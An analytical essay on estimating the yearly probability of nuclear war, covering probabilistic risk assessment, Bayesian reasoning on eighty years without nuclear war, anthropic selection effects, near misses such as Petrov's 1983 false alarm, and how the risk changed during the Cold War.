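An error of a factor of three would be small compared with the disagreements over nuclear war, where estimates of similar events differ by a factor of ninety. Reactor engineers can also detect such an error by checking against thousands of reactor-years, whereas Hellman had only 66 years of deterrence to check against, all from one world.

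### Hellman's case from the Concorde

Hellman thinks that PRA can still be useful when the catastrophe has never happened. His example in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until July 2000. A tyre then burst after hitting debris on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concordes flew so rarely that this one crash gave them a rate of 11.64 lost aircraft per million flights, compared with zero to 1.25 for the Boeing 737, depending on the version.

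Hellman argues that the danger was visible earlier. He cites the official accident report, which lists 57 cases of burst or deflated tyres on Concordes, six of which led to a pierced fuel tank. Concorde tyres failed about once in 1,500 flights on average, compared with about once in 100,000 on long-haul aircraft such as the Airbus A340. Even after the rate improved to one in 3,000 in the late 1990s, it was 33 times the Airbus rate. Hellman believes a PRA might well have led to the Concorde's grounding.

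An analyst could have used his figures to estimate the risk before the crash. Tyres failed once in 1,500 flights, and six of 57 failures pierced a tank, which comes to one pierced tank in about 14,000 flights. This chain of events alone would be more dangerous than the worst version of the 737 unless fewer than one in 56 pierced tanks led to a crash. Six punctures without a crash could not show that the chance was so low, because even if one puncture in five were fatal, there would be about a one in four chance of that record.

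The example benefits from hindsight, because Hellman knew which chain of events had ended in disaster. He also mentions cracks in the wings of four of Air France's six Concordes, parts of rudders that came off in flight, and 152 engine problems, 55 of them considered significant risks. None of these caused a crash. An analyst in 1999 would have had several warnings to consider, although the comparison with other aircraft would have made the tyres stand out.

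Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss, with heads meaning nuclear war. We learn little about how the coin is weighted from sixty-six tails in a row, but we learn more if we also notice the years when it teetered on its edge before falling. The early steps of the chains leading to nuclear war have happened many times, as tyre failures had on Concorde before its fatal crash.

For the later steps, he suggests looking at related events, as an analyst could have estimated the chance of a fuel fire on a Concorde from fires on subsonic aircraft. He proposes studying failures of conventional deterrence, such as the start of the First World War, and war games that went badly. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a game that ended in global nuclear war.

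The comparison is weakest where it relies on evidence from other settings. Leaking fuel burns for the same physical reasons on any aircraft, and engineers can correct for differences in airflow. But the leaders of 1914 did not expect nuclear retaliation, and officers in a war game know that nobody will die. We don't know how much to correct for either difference, or even in which direction the war games are biased.

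### Where a crisis differs from a machine

Hellman concedes two of the differences between deterrence and a reactor. Analysts can usually classify a cooling pump as working or failed, but crises vary continuously in severity, and it is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous. Human factors also matter much more in deterrence.

Hellman's 25% estimate of the chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired its torpedo in 1962 shows how much human decisions complicate the arithmetic. It assumes that two officers each had an independent 50% chance of wanting to fire and that both had to agree. If there were three officers and two wanted to fire, the same method gives each a two-thirds chance, so the chance that all three would agree is two thirds cubed, or about 30%. Hellman warns that the assumption that all the officers had to agree needs careful examination.

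The assumption that the officers decided independently is at least as doubtful. They shared the heat, the explosions and the lack of news, which are common causes like the flood that stops both generators. These could make the officers more likely to agree and push the chance of firing above 25%. But one officer's recklessness could make another more cautious, which would push the chance below 25%.

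Deterrence also lacks a fixed design. A pump of a given model behaves much the same at the next plant and in the next decade, so its failure record remains relevant. Arsenals, alliances, warning systems and leaders all change, and each change makes the old record less useful for predicting failure.

### How an opponent changes the calculation

An opponent can respond to a precaution and may see it as a threat, unlike the equipment failures and floods that reactor safety analysis covers. The U.S. National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study ordered by Congress, includes an example from South Asia. India could prepare its conventional forces for a rapid invasion to deter Pakistan from sponsoring terrorist attacks. Pakistan could threaten to use short-range nuclear weapons against such an invasion. India could then warn that any use of nuclear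 weapons would bring a full strategic strike. Each step is meant to prevent an attack, but together they create a path from a terrorist attack to full-scale nuclear war. Some Indian officials have suggested destroying Pakistan's weapons before it could use them, which would give Pakistan a reason to fire early.

A precaution can also open a new route to war without any decision by the opponent. The United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), Edward Toton and Scouras describe a flight on 23 August 1962 whose crew made a navigational error over Alaska. The bomber flew about 1,300 miles towards the Soviet Union and was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground station corrected it. Two months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the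 United States raised the number of these flights from 12 to 66 a day. This made the bombers safer from surprise attack, but it also gave crews more than five times as many chances to get lost, at a time when Soviet commanders were most likely to suspect an attack.

An analysis that ignores such effects can give the wrong answer about whether a measure helps. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.3% from surprise attack and 0.2% from false alarms, for a total of 0.5%. A measure that halves the risk from surprise attack lowers the total to 0.35% if nothing else changes. But if the opponent responds by putting its missiles on higher alert, and this raises the risk from false alarms by three quarters, the total is still 0.5%. If the risk from false alarms doubles, the measure makes war more likely.

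Governments may even try to seem dangerous. Hellman quotes a 1995 report for US Strategic Command that advised against appearing "too fully rational and cool-headed" and considered it useful for some elements to seem out of control. This might prevent an attack or provoke one, whereas a reactor operator gains nothing by making the plant seem unreliable.

These effects make analysis harder, but they are also a reason to attempt it. Baum (2018) argues in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that decisions about disarmament and missile alert status involve trade-offs between risks, so quantitative evaluation should arguably be central to them. For example, a government that takes its missiles off high alert reduces the danger from false alarms but may make the missiles more vulnerable to a first strike, and it has to weigh these risks whether or not it uses numbers.

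Toton and Scouras add that a complex system can fail even when none of its components does. On 26 October 1962, the day before the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile into the Pacific while other crews there prepared missiles for nuclear war. The test missile worked and its crew followed the schedule, but Washington did not know about the launch, and a Soviet observer might have taken it for an attack. Nobody knows whether the Soviets noticed, so Toton and Scouras have little basis for calling the launch a high-risk close call. It still illustrates a kind of accident that an analyst could miss by looking only for parts that fail.

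They conclude that an analysis of deterrence is incomplete without complex systems theory, which studies how a system's behaviour arises from the interactions of its parts. But Scouras acknowledges that nobody seems to have built a complex systems model of deterrence, except at a very abstract level.

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee, which included Scouras, reported in 2023 on methods for analysing nuclear risk but did not estimate the risk itself. It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and said that human intentions and perceptions add to the uncertainty. Analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. The committee found the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given these uncertainties and decision makers' differing attitudes towards risk.

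The committee also identified seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. It warned that the list was not exhaustive, and that analysts must include every class they can envision or they will underestimate the risk. The classes also overlap, since an accident can lead to a war that begins with mistaken information. An analyst who adds up overlapping classes as if they were separate will count some wars twice, which could make the total too high.

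The committee was more positive about narrower questions. It thought that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute risks, and easier to communicate. It said analysts can usefully address questions such as which nuclear facilities to inspect, how often to inspect them, and how likely a sensor at a border crossing is to detect a given level of radiation.

A National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings learning how the American government analyses nuclear risk. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), its report, advises analysts to calculate the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities that take account of both sides' earlier decisions. It notes, for example, that reducing American vulnerabilities can affect what adversaries do.

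In the surprise-attack example, this means estimating the chance of a false-alarm war given that the new measure is in place and the opponent has seen it. PRA can therefore represent an opponent who reacts, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. Engineers can test a generator hundreds of times, but nobody can observe a government's response to the same measure under the same conditions more than once.

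The committee found many government studies of specific questions, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. The main exception was at Strategic Command, whose analysts assess the risk of "strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary and update their assessment daily. The commander summarises it each week for the secretary of defence, and the president received at least two briefings on it early in the war in Ukraine. The assessment is qualitative. It leaves out minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent launches, so it excludes the route to war that Barrett and colleagues tried to measure.

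The committee also found that long-standing rules on intelligence oversight keep American intelligence agencies from analysing how adversaries interact with American plans. Policymakers often combine intelligence reports with their own judgement, or plan for the worst case or the most likely one. The National Academies considered both approaches too narrow, because studying a wider range of scenarios improves the chance of spotting a rare catastrophe before it happens. They concluded that no part of the government could yet carry out the broad analysis that its deterrence strategy required.

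### Whether we need a number

In *An existential discussion* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2021), Hellman debates whether anyone needs to quantify the risk of nuclear war with his friend Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the basic protocols of the internet. They disagree on that question, but both call the risk unacceptable and want to reduce it.

Hellman argues that general statements give us no way to decide between Schlesinger and McNamara. With even a rough number, each side has to justify its position in a way that others can check, and people can discuss what level of risk is acceptable. He asks those who accept neither his approach nor Cerf's what evidence they have that the risk is acceptable, and whether we can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose risk is totally unknown.

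Cerf replies that many people find mathematical arguments confusing, that others can twist estimates to support whatever they want, and that some would dispute even a high figure from an official study. He prefers Hellman's analogy, in which a man in an explosive vest sits down next to you and explains that he can't set it off because one button is in Washington and the other in Moscow. You would get away as fast as you could, without asking for the annual probability. Cerf also thinks the many lucky escapes on record make numbers unnecessary, and that any positive risk of global nuclear war is unacceptable.

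Cerf's image may well persuade more people than a calculation would, but it is less helpful for choosing a policy. You can easily move away from the man, and doing so removes the danger to you. No government has such a simple escape, and Hellman himself thinks that some risk would remain even after abolition. If every available policy carries some risk, then rejecting any positive risk rules out all of them, so we have to compare larger risks with smaller ones.

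Hellman is right that numbers make disagreements easier to examine. Putting Bundy's and Kennedy's odds into the same calculation, for example, shows how much of the dispute about the yearly risk comes from disagreement over whether crises escalate. We can get this benefit without trusting the final figure. Cerf's worry about misuse applies mostly to that figure, since people can quote a percentage without its assumptions.

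### Weak points, rankings and totals

PRA is most useful for finding weak points, which may not require probabilities. Scouras considers it far less mature for problems in which people adapt to one another, and cites a government assessment of bioterrorism that a National Academy of Sciences report sharply criticised. He still thinks mapping the paths to nuclear war is valuable, even if analysts miss some and can't assign probabilities to every step. Hellman uses the method this way when he points to orders that remain in force during a crisis. The American fighters sent to protect the stray U-2 in 1962 carried nuclear missiles because commanders feared they might have to stop Soviet bombers. Someone checking those orders could have seen the danger without knowing how likely it was.

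Ranking measures by how much they reduce risk is harder, but errors sometimes cancel out. In Barrett and colleagues' model, keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts removes about two thirds of the median risk from false alarms. If leaders are ten times less likely to launch on a false alarm than the model assumes, the risks with and without the measure both fall by about a factor of ten, and the measure still removes about two thirds. The error cancels because the same uncertain number multiplies both risks. This doesn't help when we compare false alarms with deliberate escalation, because those depend on different unknowns. A ranking can also fail if an opponent responds to one measure and not to another.

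To estimate a total yearly probability, analysts must find all the important chains of events, avoid counting any twice, and estimate the final steps and the opponent's responses without direct evidence. Scouras thinks that even a very wide range of estimates would be useful, because it would undermine the common confidence that the risk is low. Such a range should equally undermine confidence that the risk is about 1%.

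## What the decades without nuclear war show about the yearly figure

The only direct evidence about the yearly chance of nuclear war is the eighty years from 1946 to 2025, which passed without one. Some people think this record shows that deterrence is safe, and others think the world was lucky. To judge between these views, we can calculate how likely the record would be at different yearly rates.

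If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of eighty years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. That is 92% at 0.1% a year, 45% at 1%, 9% at 3%, and 0.02%, or about one in 4,600, at 10%.

Statisticians often reject a yearly risk p if it would produce 80 years without nuclear war less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)⁸⁰ equal to 0.05 gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/80), or about 0.963, so the upper limit is about 3.7% a year. Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. There is no lower limit, because a risk of zero fits the record perfectly. Anyone who thinks the risk is well above zero needs other evidence, such as crises and false alarms.

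Lundgren ran the same test on large conventional wars and found that 66 years without one were consistent with any rate up to 4.4% a year. He also cites the political theorist Jack Levy, who counted nine general wars, each involving two-thirds of the great powers, between 1495 and 1945. That is a rate of 2.6% for each year that began without such a war under way. At that rate, the chance of going 66 years without a general war is about 18%. The long peace is therefore some evidence that nuclear weapons prevent major wars, but it could easily have happened even if they prevented none.

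### Updating on eighty quiet years

Bayes' theorem lets us combine the record with what we believed beforehand. Suppose we start by treating yearly chances of 0.1%, 1% and 10% as equally likely. We multiply the starting probability of each rate by the chance of eighty years without nuclear war at that rate, then divide each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

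| Yearly chance of war | Starting probability | Chance of 80 quiet years | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 92.3% | 30.8% | 67% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 44.8% | 14.9% | 33% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 0.02% | 0.007% | 0.02% |

Eighty years without nuclear war all but exclude a yearly risk of 10%, so Hellman was right to reject that figure. They hardly help to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, because eighty such years are only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began 90% sure of 1%, with 0.1% as the only alternative, would still be 81% sure of it today. It would take about 250 years without nuclear war, counting those already past, for the record to be ten times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

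Eighty years without nuclear war do count as evidence against the top of Hellman's range. The chance of going that long without one is 77% if the yearly risk is a third of a percent, the bottom of the range, and 9% if it is 3%, the top. The outcome is therefore almost nine times as likely at the bottom as at the top.

### How the answer depends on the starting point

A person who doesn't want to choose three rates can use a general rule. The best known is Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which Barrett and colleagues' averages for launch decisions follow. Under this rule, if s events have occurred in n trials, the chance of an event on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With each year as a trial and no nuclear wars in eighty years, this gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the next year.

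Laplace's rule starts by treating every annual chance as equally likely, so it puts 90% of the starting weight on rates above 10% a year, rates that almost nobody believes. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 100%. Lundgren uses it where he assumes no prior knowledge. It gives an annual chance of 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

Both rules in effect add imaginary years to the record. Laplace adds one year with a war and one without, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a year of each. The record contains no nuclear wars, so the estimated risk comes entirely from the imaginary ones. Laplace's 1.2% therefore doesn't confirm Hellman's 1%, although the two are close.

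A third starting point spreads belief evenly across powers of ten, so that the yearly chance is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. If the range runs from 0.01% to 10%, eighty years without nuclear war give an estimate of about 0.3% for the next year. If it runs down to 0.001%, the estimate is about 0.2%. The same eighty years can therefore support estimates from 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on what we assumed beforehand.

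The choice of starting year matters less.

| Counting starts after | Reason | Quiet years to 2025 | Chance of them at 1% a year | 95% upper limit | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | End of the Second World War | 80 | 45% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test | 76 | 47% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1955 | Start of the period in Hellman's 2021 chapter | 70 | 49% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
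| 1960 | Hellman's date for deterrence in the present sense | 65 | 52% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Counting the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a nuclear war makes a much larger difference. One war in 81 years raises the Jeffreys estimate from 0.6% to 1.8% and Laplace's from 1.2% to 2.4%. Rodriguez points out that there was no threat of retaliation, and Baum and colleagues add that World War II began before nuclear weapons existed. Neither condition is likely to return, which is a good reason to leave the bombing out.

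All these figures assume a constant rate. If the risk rose and fell, they describe an average over the period, which may be far from the risk today.

### Survivors can only observe survival

The calculations so far treat the decades without nuclear war as a record that could have turned out differently, but if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* summarises this objection before criticising it: even if nuclear war destroyed humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, you would still find yourself in one where it did not happen.

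Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out a simple version for natural disasters. Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. In half of all possible histories no eruption happens, and in another 5% an eruption happens but people survive. So among the histories that contain people, only one in eleven contains an eruption. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

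They include global nuclear war among the risks that could end humanity, but their paper is mainly about asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. Baum and colleagues apply the argument to nuclear war and infer that the continuing risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book on the statistics of extreme events, treats this kind of bias as negligible in the record of wars before 1960. It says the probability of a conflict affecting all of humanity rose considerably after that, especially because of nuclear weapons.

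Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the objection is mistaken even for extinction. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where each generation faces some chance of a huge eruption that may end all life. Jack uses the geological record to estimate how often eruptions happen. Jill studies the same record from Mars, where there is no such danger. Because she could have found a dead Earth, she has no survivor's bias and should conclude that the true rate is close to the observed one. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth, plus the fact that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So he should reach the same conclusion.

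The 5.5 in the volcano example is correct as the ratio of the true chance of an eruption to the frequency Jack should expect to find in the record. If he knew that the true chance was one in two per period, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. That doesn't mean he should believe the true chance is one in two if he finds eruptions in one period in eleven. Suppose the record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, both of which life survived. Exactly two eruptions in 22 periods are about 5,000 times more likely if the chance is one in eleven than if it is one in two. The chance of surviving both is 1% either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

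Thomas argues that survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Another forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against correcting for the effect, though its writer says they are extremely uncertain.

The remaining disagreement is about whether our own existence can count as evidence. Thomas has to assume that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever live, and he expects this to be controversial. A thought experiment in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* makes his conclusion easier to accept. In it, a universe has 100 worlds at low nuclear risk and 100 at high risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% in the first group and 1% in the second, about 92 and 45 worlds survive eighty years. A survivor who doesn't know which group she is in should think she is about twice as likely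 to be in the low-risk group, as in the ordinary calculation. But this way of counting gives extra weight to theories on which more people exist, and some philosophers reject that.

Thomas's argument seems stronger to us, because the objection requires Jack to ignore his knowledge that life on Earth has lasted. But we can see how much the question matters for nuclear war without settling it.

### Extinction and wars with many survivors

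Most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. The essay *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* extends the selection argument to any past threat that would have greatly reduced the world's population, on the grounds that more people find themselves in histories without such a disaster. We can calculate the size of this effect by weighting each possible history by the number of people alive in it. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen living person would look back on eighty years without nuclear war, assuming that at most one war happens and that the population doesn't recover.

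| Share of people a war leaves alive | War rate 0.1% a year | War rate 1% a year | War rate 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 92% | 45% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 93% | 47% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 98% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% | 2% |
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The selection effect is tiny for a war that kills a tenth of humanity. A comment in the forum discussion *nuclear war anthropics* makes the same point without numbers. Lundgren assumes that a war followed by nuclear winter would kill 80%. Even then, decades without nuclear war would be very strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%. They would barely help distinguish 1% from 0.1%, but they help little with that even without the selection effect. A 10% rate would fit the record only if a war would kill nearly everyone.

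The absence of small nuclear wars is also evidence about large ones. A war that ended civilisation would probably begin with the use of one or a few weapons, and some first uses would go no further. Survivors would have recorded those. Hellman's range for the share of first uses that escalate to full-scale war is 10% to 50%. At 50%, the absence of small wars limits the chance of first use to about 7.4% a year and the chance of full-scale war to about 3.7%. At 10%, the limits are about 4.1% and 0.4%. This reasoning fails only if escalation is almost certain.

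Ćirković and colleagues add that selection matters little when we can estimate a danger from evidence outside our own history. For example, astronomers can judge the risk from a passing black hole by surveying the stars near the sun. We can't survey other planets for nuclear wars, so the closest substitute is to count crises and false alarms, most of which people would survive.

### Near misses as luck or as safeguards

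We can't tell from the decades without nuclear war whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.1%, so much of the argument is about the occasions when war seemed close. Baum and colleagues cite two studies that reach opposite conclusions. Patricia Lewis and colleagues (2014), writing for Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais (2017) argued that none since the Second World War did. Benoît Pelopidas, one of Lewis's co-authors, has long argued that historians underrate the part luck played.

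The political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz had a similar debate earlier. Waltz held that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war nearly zero, and Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could still cause one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined how such mishaps happened, including the alarm of November 1979, when American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening. According to press reports, an operator had loaded a training tape by mistake. Sagan found that the images came from a software test, whose data had somehow passed to the live display at the main warning centre and to three other command posts at the same time. If he is right, the incident was more worrying than the press reports suggested, because one fault gave the same false picture to several headquarters that might otherwise have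 checked one another.

In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller also thought that a major war was very unlikely, but for different reasons from Waltz. He quotes Waltz and Robert Art, who wrote that the probability of war between America and Russia was "practically nil" because of military planning and the fear of escalation. Mueller argues instead that war was unlikely because both superpowers remembered the Second World War and were satisfied with their positions after it, Soviet ideology favoured revolution over conquest, and both sides expected any war between them to grow. He calls deterrence "remarkably firm". On his account, near misses matter less than they seem to, because a mistake is unlikely to start a war that neither side wants.

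His reasons are strongest against deliberate war. A leader who believes missiles are already on the way may launch without any grievance worth a war.

Counting near misses won't settle the yearly risk, because the count depends on how a near miss is defined and on what governments release. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve situations in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. His definition includes any crisis in which a top leader put nuclear forces on higher alert, even if only to protect them. Eight of the twelve involved an enemy that had no nuclear weapons of its own at the time, and all twelve fall between 1948 and 1973. Leaders may have become more cautious after that, or the records of later discussions may still be secret. Bennett notes that officials have strong incentives to hide close calls and occasionally reasons to exaggerate them.

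Each near miss is also evidence about both factors in the yearly risk from false alarms: the number of serious alarms and the chance that each one leads to war. A newly discovered alarm that ended harmlessly raises our estimate of the first and lowers our estimate of the second. In Lundgren's model, for example, the Able Archer exercise counts as three separate chances for a fatal mistake. Leaving it out raises the chance of a mistake per unit of mishap risk from 1.4% to 1.7%, but the total chance of war from mishaps falls only from 34.9% to 33.2% because the two effects nearly cancel. The estimate depends much more on whether we count an incident as a failure that somebody happened to correct or as a test that the system passed.

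### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov's alarm is the best-known case that people read in both ways. He was a lieutenant colonel in charge of a warning bunker south of Moscow, and according to Lundgren he violated standard procedure by calling the satellite's report false. The five missiles it showed could have carried fifty warheads, and Petrov could not have known whether more would follow. Years later he said that the system had been operating for only a few months and that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Soviet authorities later concluded that sunlight had caused a false reading in the satellite's sensors.

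Under the interpretation that luck prevented war, the Soviet system failed, and the outcome depended on who was on duty. Most officers would have followed the procedure and reported the warning as real. Leaders who already feared an American attack would then have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

On the safeguards reading, the system worked. The Soviet Union had put a person between the satellite and the leadership to exercise judgment, and he did. If he had passed on the warning, his superiors could have noticed the same oddities and waited for radar to confirm it.

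We can put numbers on these readings. Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war at 40% if Petrov had not declared the alarm false. If 80% of officers would have passed it on as genuine, the alarm had a 32% chance of ending in war. For the safeguards reading, suppose only 20% would have passed it on and the leadership would then have launched in one case in a hundred, which makes the chance 0.2%. The 80%, 20% and one-in-a-hundred figures are our own illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

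| | Luck reading | Safeguards reading |
|---|---|---|
| Officer passes on the warning as real | 80% | 20% |
| Leaders launch if he does | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that the alarm ends in war | 32% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk, with one such alarm in eighty years | 0.4% | 0.0025% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of 160, but both are compatible with eighty years without nuclear war. That record barely helps us choose between them. It had a 68% chance of occurring on the luck reading and a 99.8% chance on the safeguards reading, so if we thought the two equally likely beforehand, we should now give the safeguards reading a probability of about 59%.

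Several false alarms and near misses that ended harmlessly are stronger evidence than one. Lundgren lists six occasions on which a warning or a misread exercise could have led one side to launch: the 1979 alarm, two alarms caused by a faulty computer chip in 1980, Petrov's alarm, Able Archer, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. If each had carried a 32% chance of war, the chance of getting through all six without war would have been about 10%. People who prefer the luck reading must accept either that the world was quite lucky or that most of the other five were much less dangerous than Petrov's alarm. The second is plausible. In 1995, for instance, the radar showed only one missile and there was no crisis.

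### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would show what stopped each alarm. If officers stopped most of them by following procedures, such as checking a satellite report against radar, we can expect the same procedures to stop similar alarms in future. If an officer had to break a rule, as Petrov apparently did, the next officer may not do the same. Soviet records from the months before September 1983 would help, because other officers may have dealt with false warnings from the new satellites. So would records of what Petrov's superiors did after his call, and of the confirmation they would have needed before advising a launch.

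Governments could also gather new evidence by testing their warning crews with realistic, unannounced false alarms and counting how many officers pass on a doubtful warning. Testing national leaders this way would be dangerous, however, and leaders who knew it was a test would not behave as they would in a real emergency.

Later research has shown that some incidents were more dangerous than leaders knew at the time, but it can also make an incident look less dangerous. Baum and colleagues cite one account of the 1962 submarine incident in which the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to permit a nuclear launch, and a later account in which the submarine never came close to launching.

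Bennett compares this kind of research with work on airline safety and anaesthesia, where studying near misses has made accidents much rarer. Those fields have many incidents to learn from, and few people in them are trying to cause a disaster. American warning records contain many incidents only at the lowest level. In the records that Barrett and colleagues used, only six alarms in seven years, at most one in fifty of the total, got past the first level, which is good evidence that the early checks work. But six alarms, none of which led to a launch, are too few to show that the last checks are reliable. Even if each alarm had a 39% chance of getting past the last checks, there would be a one in twenty chance that the checks would stop all six.

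## How the risk has risen and fallen since 1945

We can at best estimate an average yearly risk from the eighty years without nuclear war, and an average doesn't show whether much of the danger was concentrated in a few weeks. To follow the risk as it changed, we need a hazard rate that varies over time.

Divide the years into short intervals, such as days. If the hazard rate during an interval is h per year and the interval lasts t years, the chance of getting through it without war is e^(−h × t). To get the chance of avoiding war over a long period, we multiply these chances together, which means adding the exponents. If H is the sum of h × t over all the intervals, the cumulative probability of war is

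1 − e^(−H)

Suppose a crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of avoiding war is then two in three, so e^(−H) is 2/3 and H is 0.405. A year with a 1% chance of war has an H of about 0.01. The crisis therefore carries about as much risk as 40 years at 1% a year, which also leave a two-in-three chance of avoiding war (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

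If the crisis lasts thirteen days, the hazard rate during it is 0.405 divided by 13/365, or about 11 per year. A rate can be higher than one because it is not a probability. This rate is more than a thousand times that of an ordinary year with a 1% risk of war.

| Chance that a crisis ends in war | H | Years at 1% with the same risk | Years at 0.1% with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's odds for Cuba) | 0.010 | 1 | 10 |
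| 10% (Hellman's lower figure) | 0.105 | 10 | 105 |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower odds) | 0.405 | 40 | 405 |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher odds) | 0.693 | 69 | 693 |

If the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, and each other year from 1946 to 2025 had a 0.1% chance, then those thirteen days carried more than four fifths of the period's risk. With Bundy's odds, the crisis adds only about as much risk as ten ordinary years.

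### Berlin and Cuba

Theories of deterrence disagree about when the danger should have been greatest. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare 1990) compares two. In the classical theory, governments avoid war when they expect more damage than they can accept. The danger is greatest while arsenals are small or lopsided, because one side might strike before the other can retaliate. On this view, the superpowers passed through an unstable period and reached secure mutual deterrence around 1974.

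Kugler and Zagare prefer power transition theory, which holds that leaders weigh possible gains against possible losses even in the nuclear age. In this theory, war is unlikely while one state is much stronger. It becomes possible when a dissatisfied rival catches up, and remains possible after the rival pulls ahead. In about half of past cases, one major power catching up with another led to a major war.

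Neither theory fits the whole Cold War. The worst crises came in 1961 and 1962, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with power transition theory. The alarms of 1983 came when the two sides were roughly equal, about nine years after they should have been safe according to the classical theory. Both theories imply, however, that the hazard rate changes as arsenals do.

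In October 1961, the immediate danger in Berlin came from soldiers. Hellman points out that any tank commander at Checkpoint Charlie could have started a firefight.

The Cuban Missile Crisis grew over several months. Seven months before it began, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested blowing up an American ship in Guantánamo Bay and blaming Cuba, to build support for an invasion. In the month before, Kennedy and Khrushchev each publicly committed to positions that later made it harder to back down. Midterm elections were approaching, and members of Congress were demanding an invasion. The day before the crisis broke, American forces began an exercise to seize an island from a fictitious dictator called Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards.

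On 16 November 1962, more than two weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that their forces were in an "optimum posture" to bomb and invade Cuba. The hazard rate probably rose for months before the thirteen days of the crisis and took weeks to fall afterwards.

### Locks, the hotline and détente

Several changes in the following years lowered the risk. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made an unauthorised launch harder. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow so that leaders could clear up a misunderstanding within hours. During the Cuban crisis, messages had sometimes taken most of a day.

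Tension between the United States and the Soviet Union eased in the 1970s, a period known as détente. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, and in 1972 they limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. Limits like these can make a first strike less attractive, and they make each side's forces more predictable.

The risk fell unevenly. Hellman lists episodes from these years that he considers less dangerous than the Cuban crisis but capable of leading to a similar one. McNamara said that the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 "damn near" led to war between the superpowers. In October 1969, President Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert, hoping that Soviet leaders would think him reckless. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. A hotline doesn't help when a president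 wants to seem dangerous, and détente didn't stop the superpowers from backing opposite sides in regional wars.

### The early 1980s and the end of the Cold War

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente. Several dangers came close together in 1983. In June an American war game, Proud Prophet, escalated out of control and ended with hundreds of millions of simulated deaths. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, including an American congressman. Petrov's false alarm came less than four weeks later, and Able Archer followed in November. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defence, called that exercise "one of the potentially most dangerous episodes of the Cold War".

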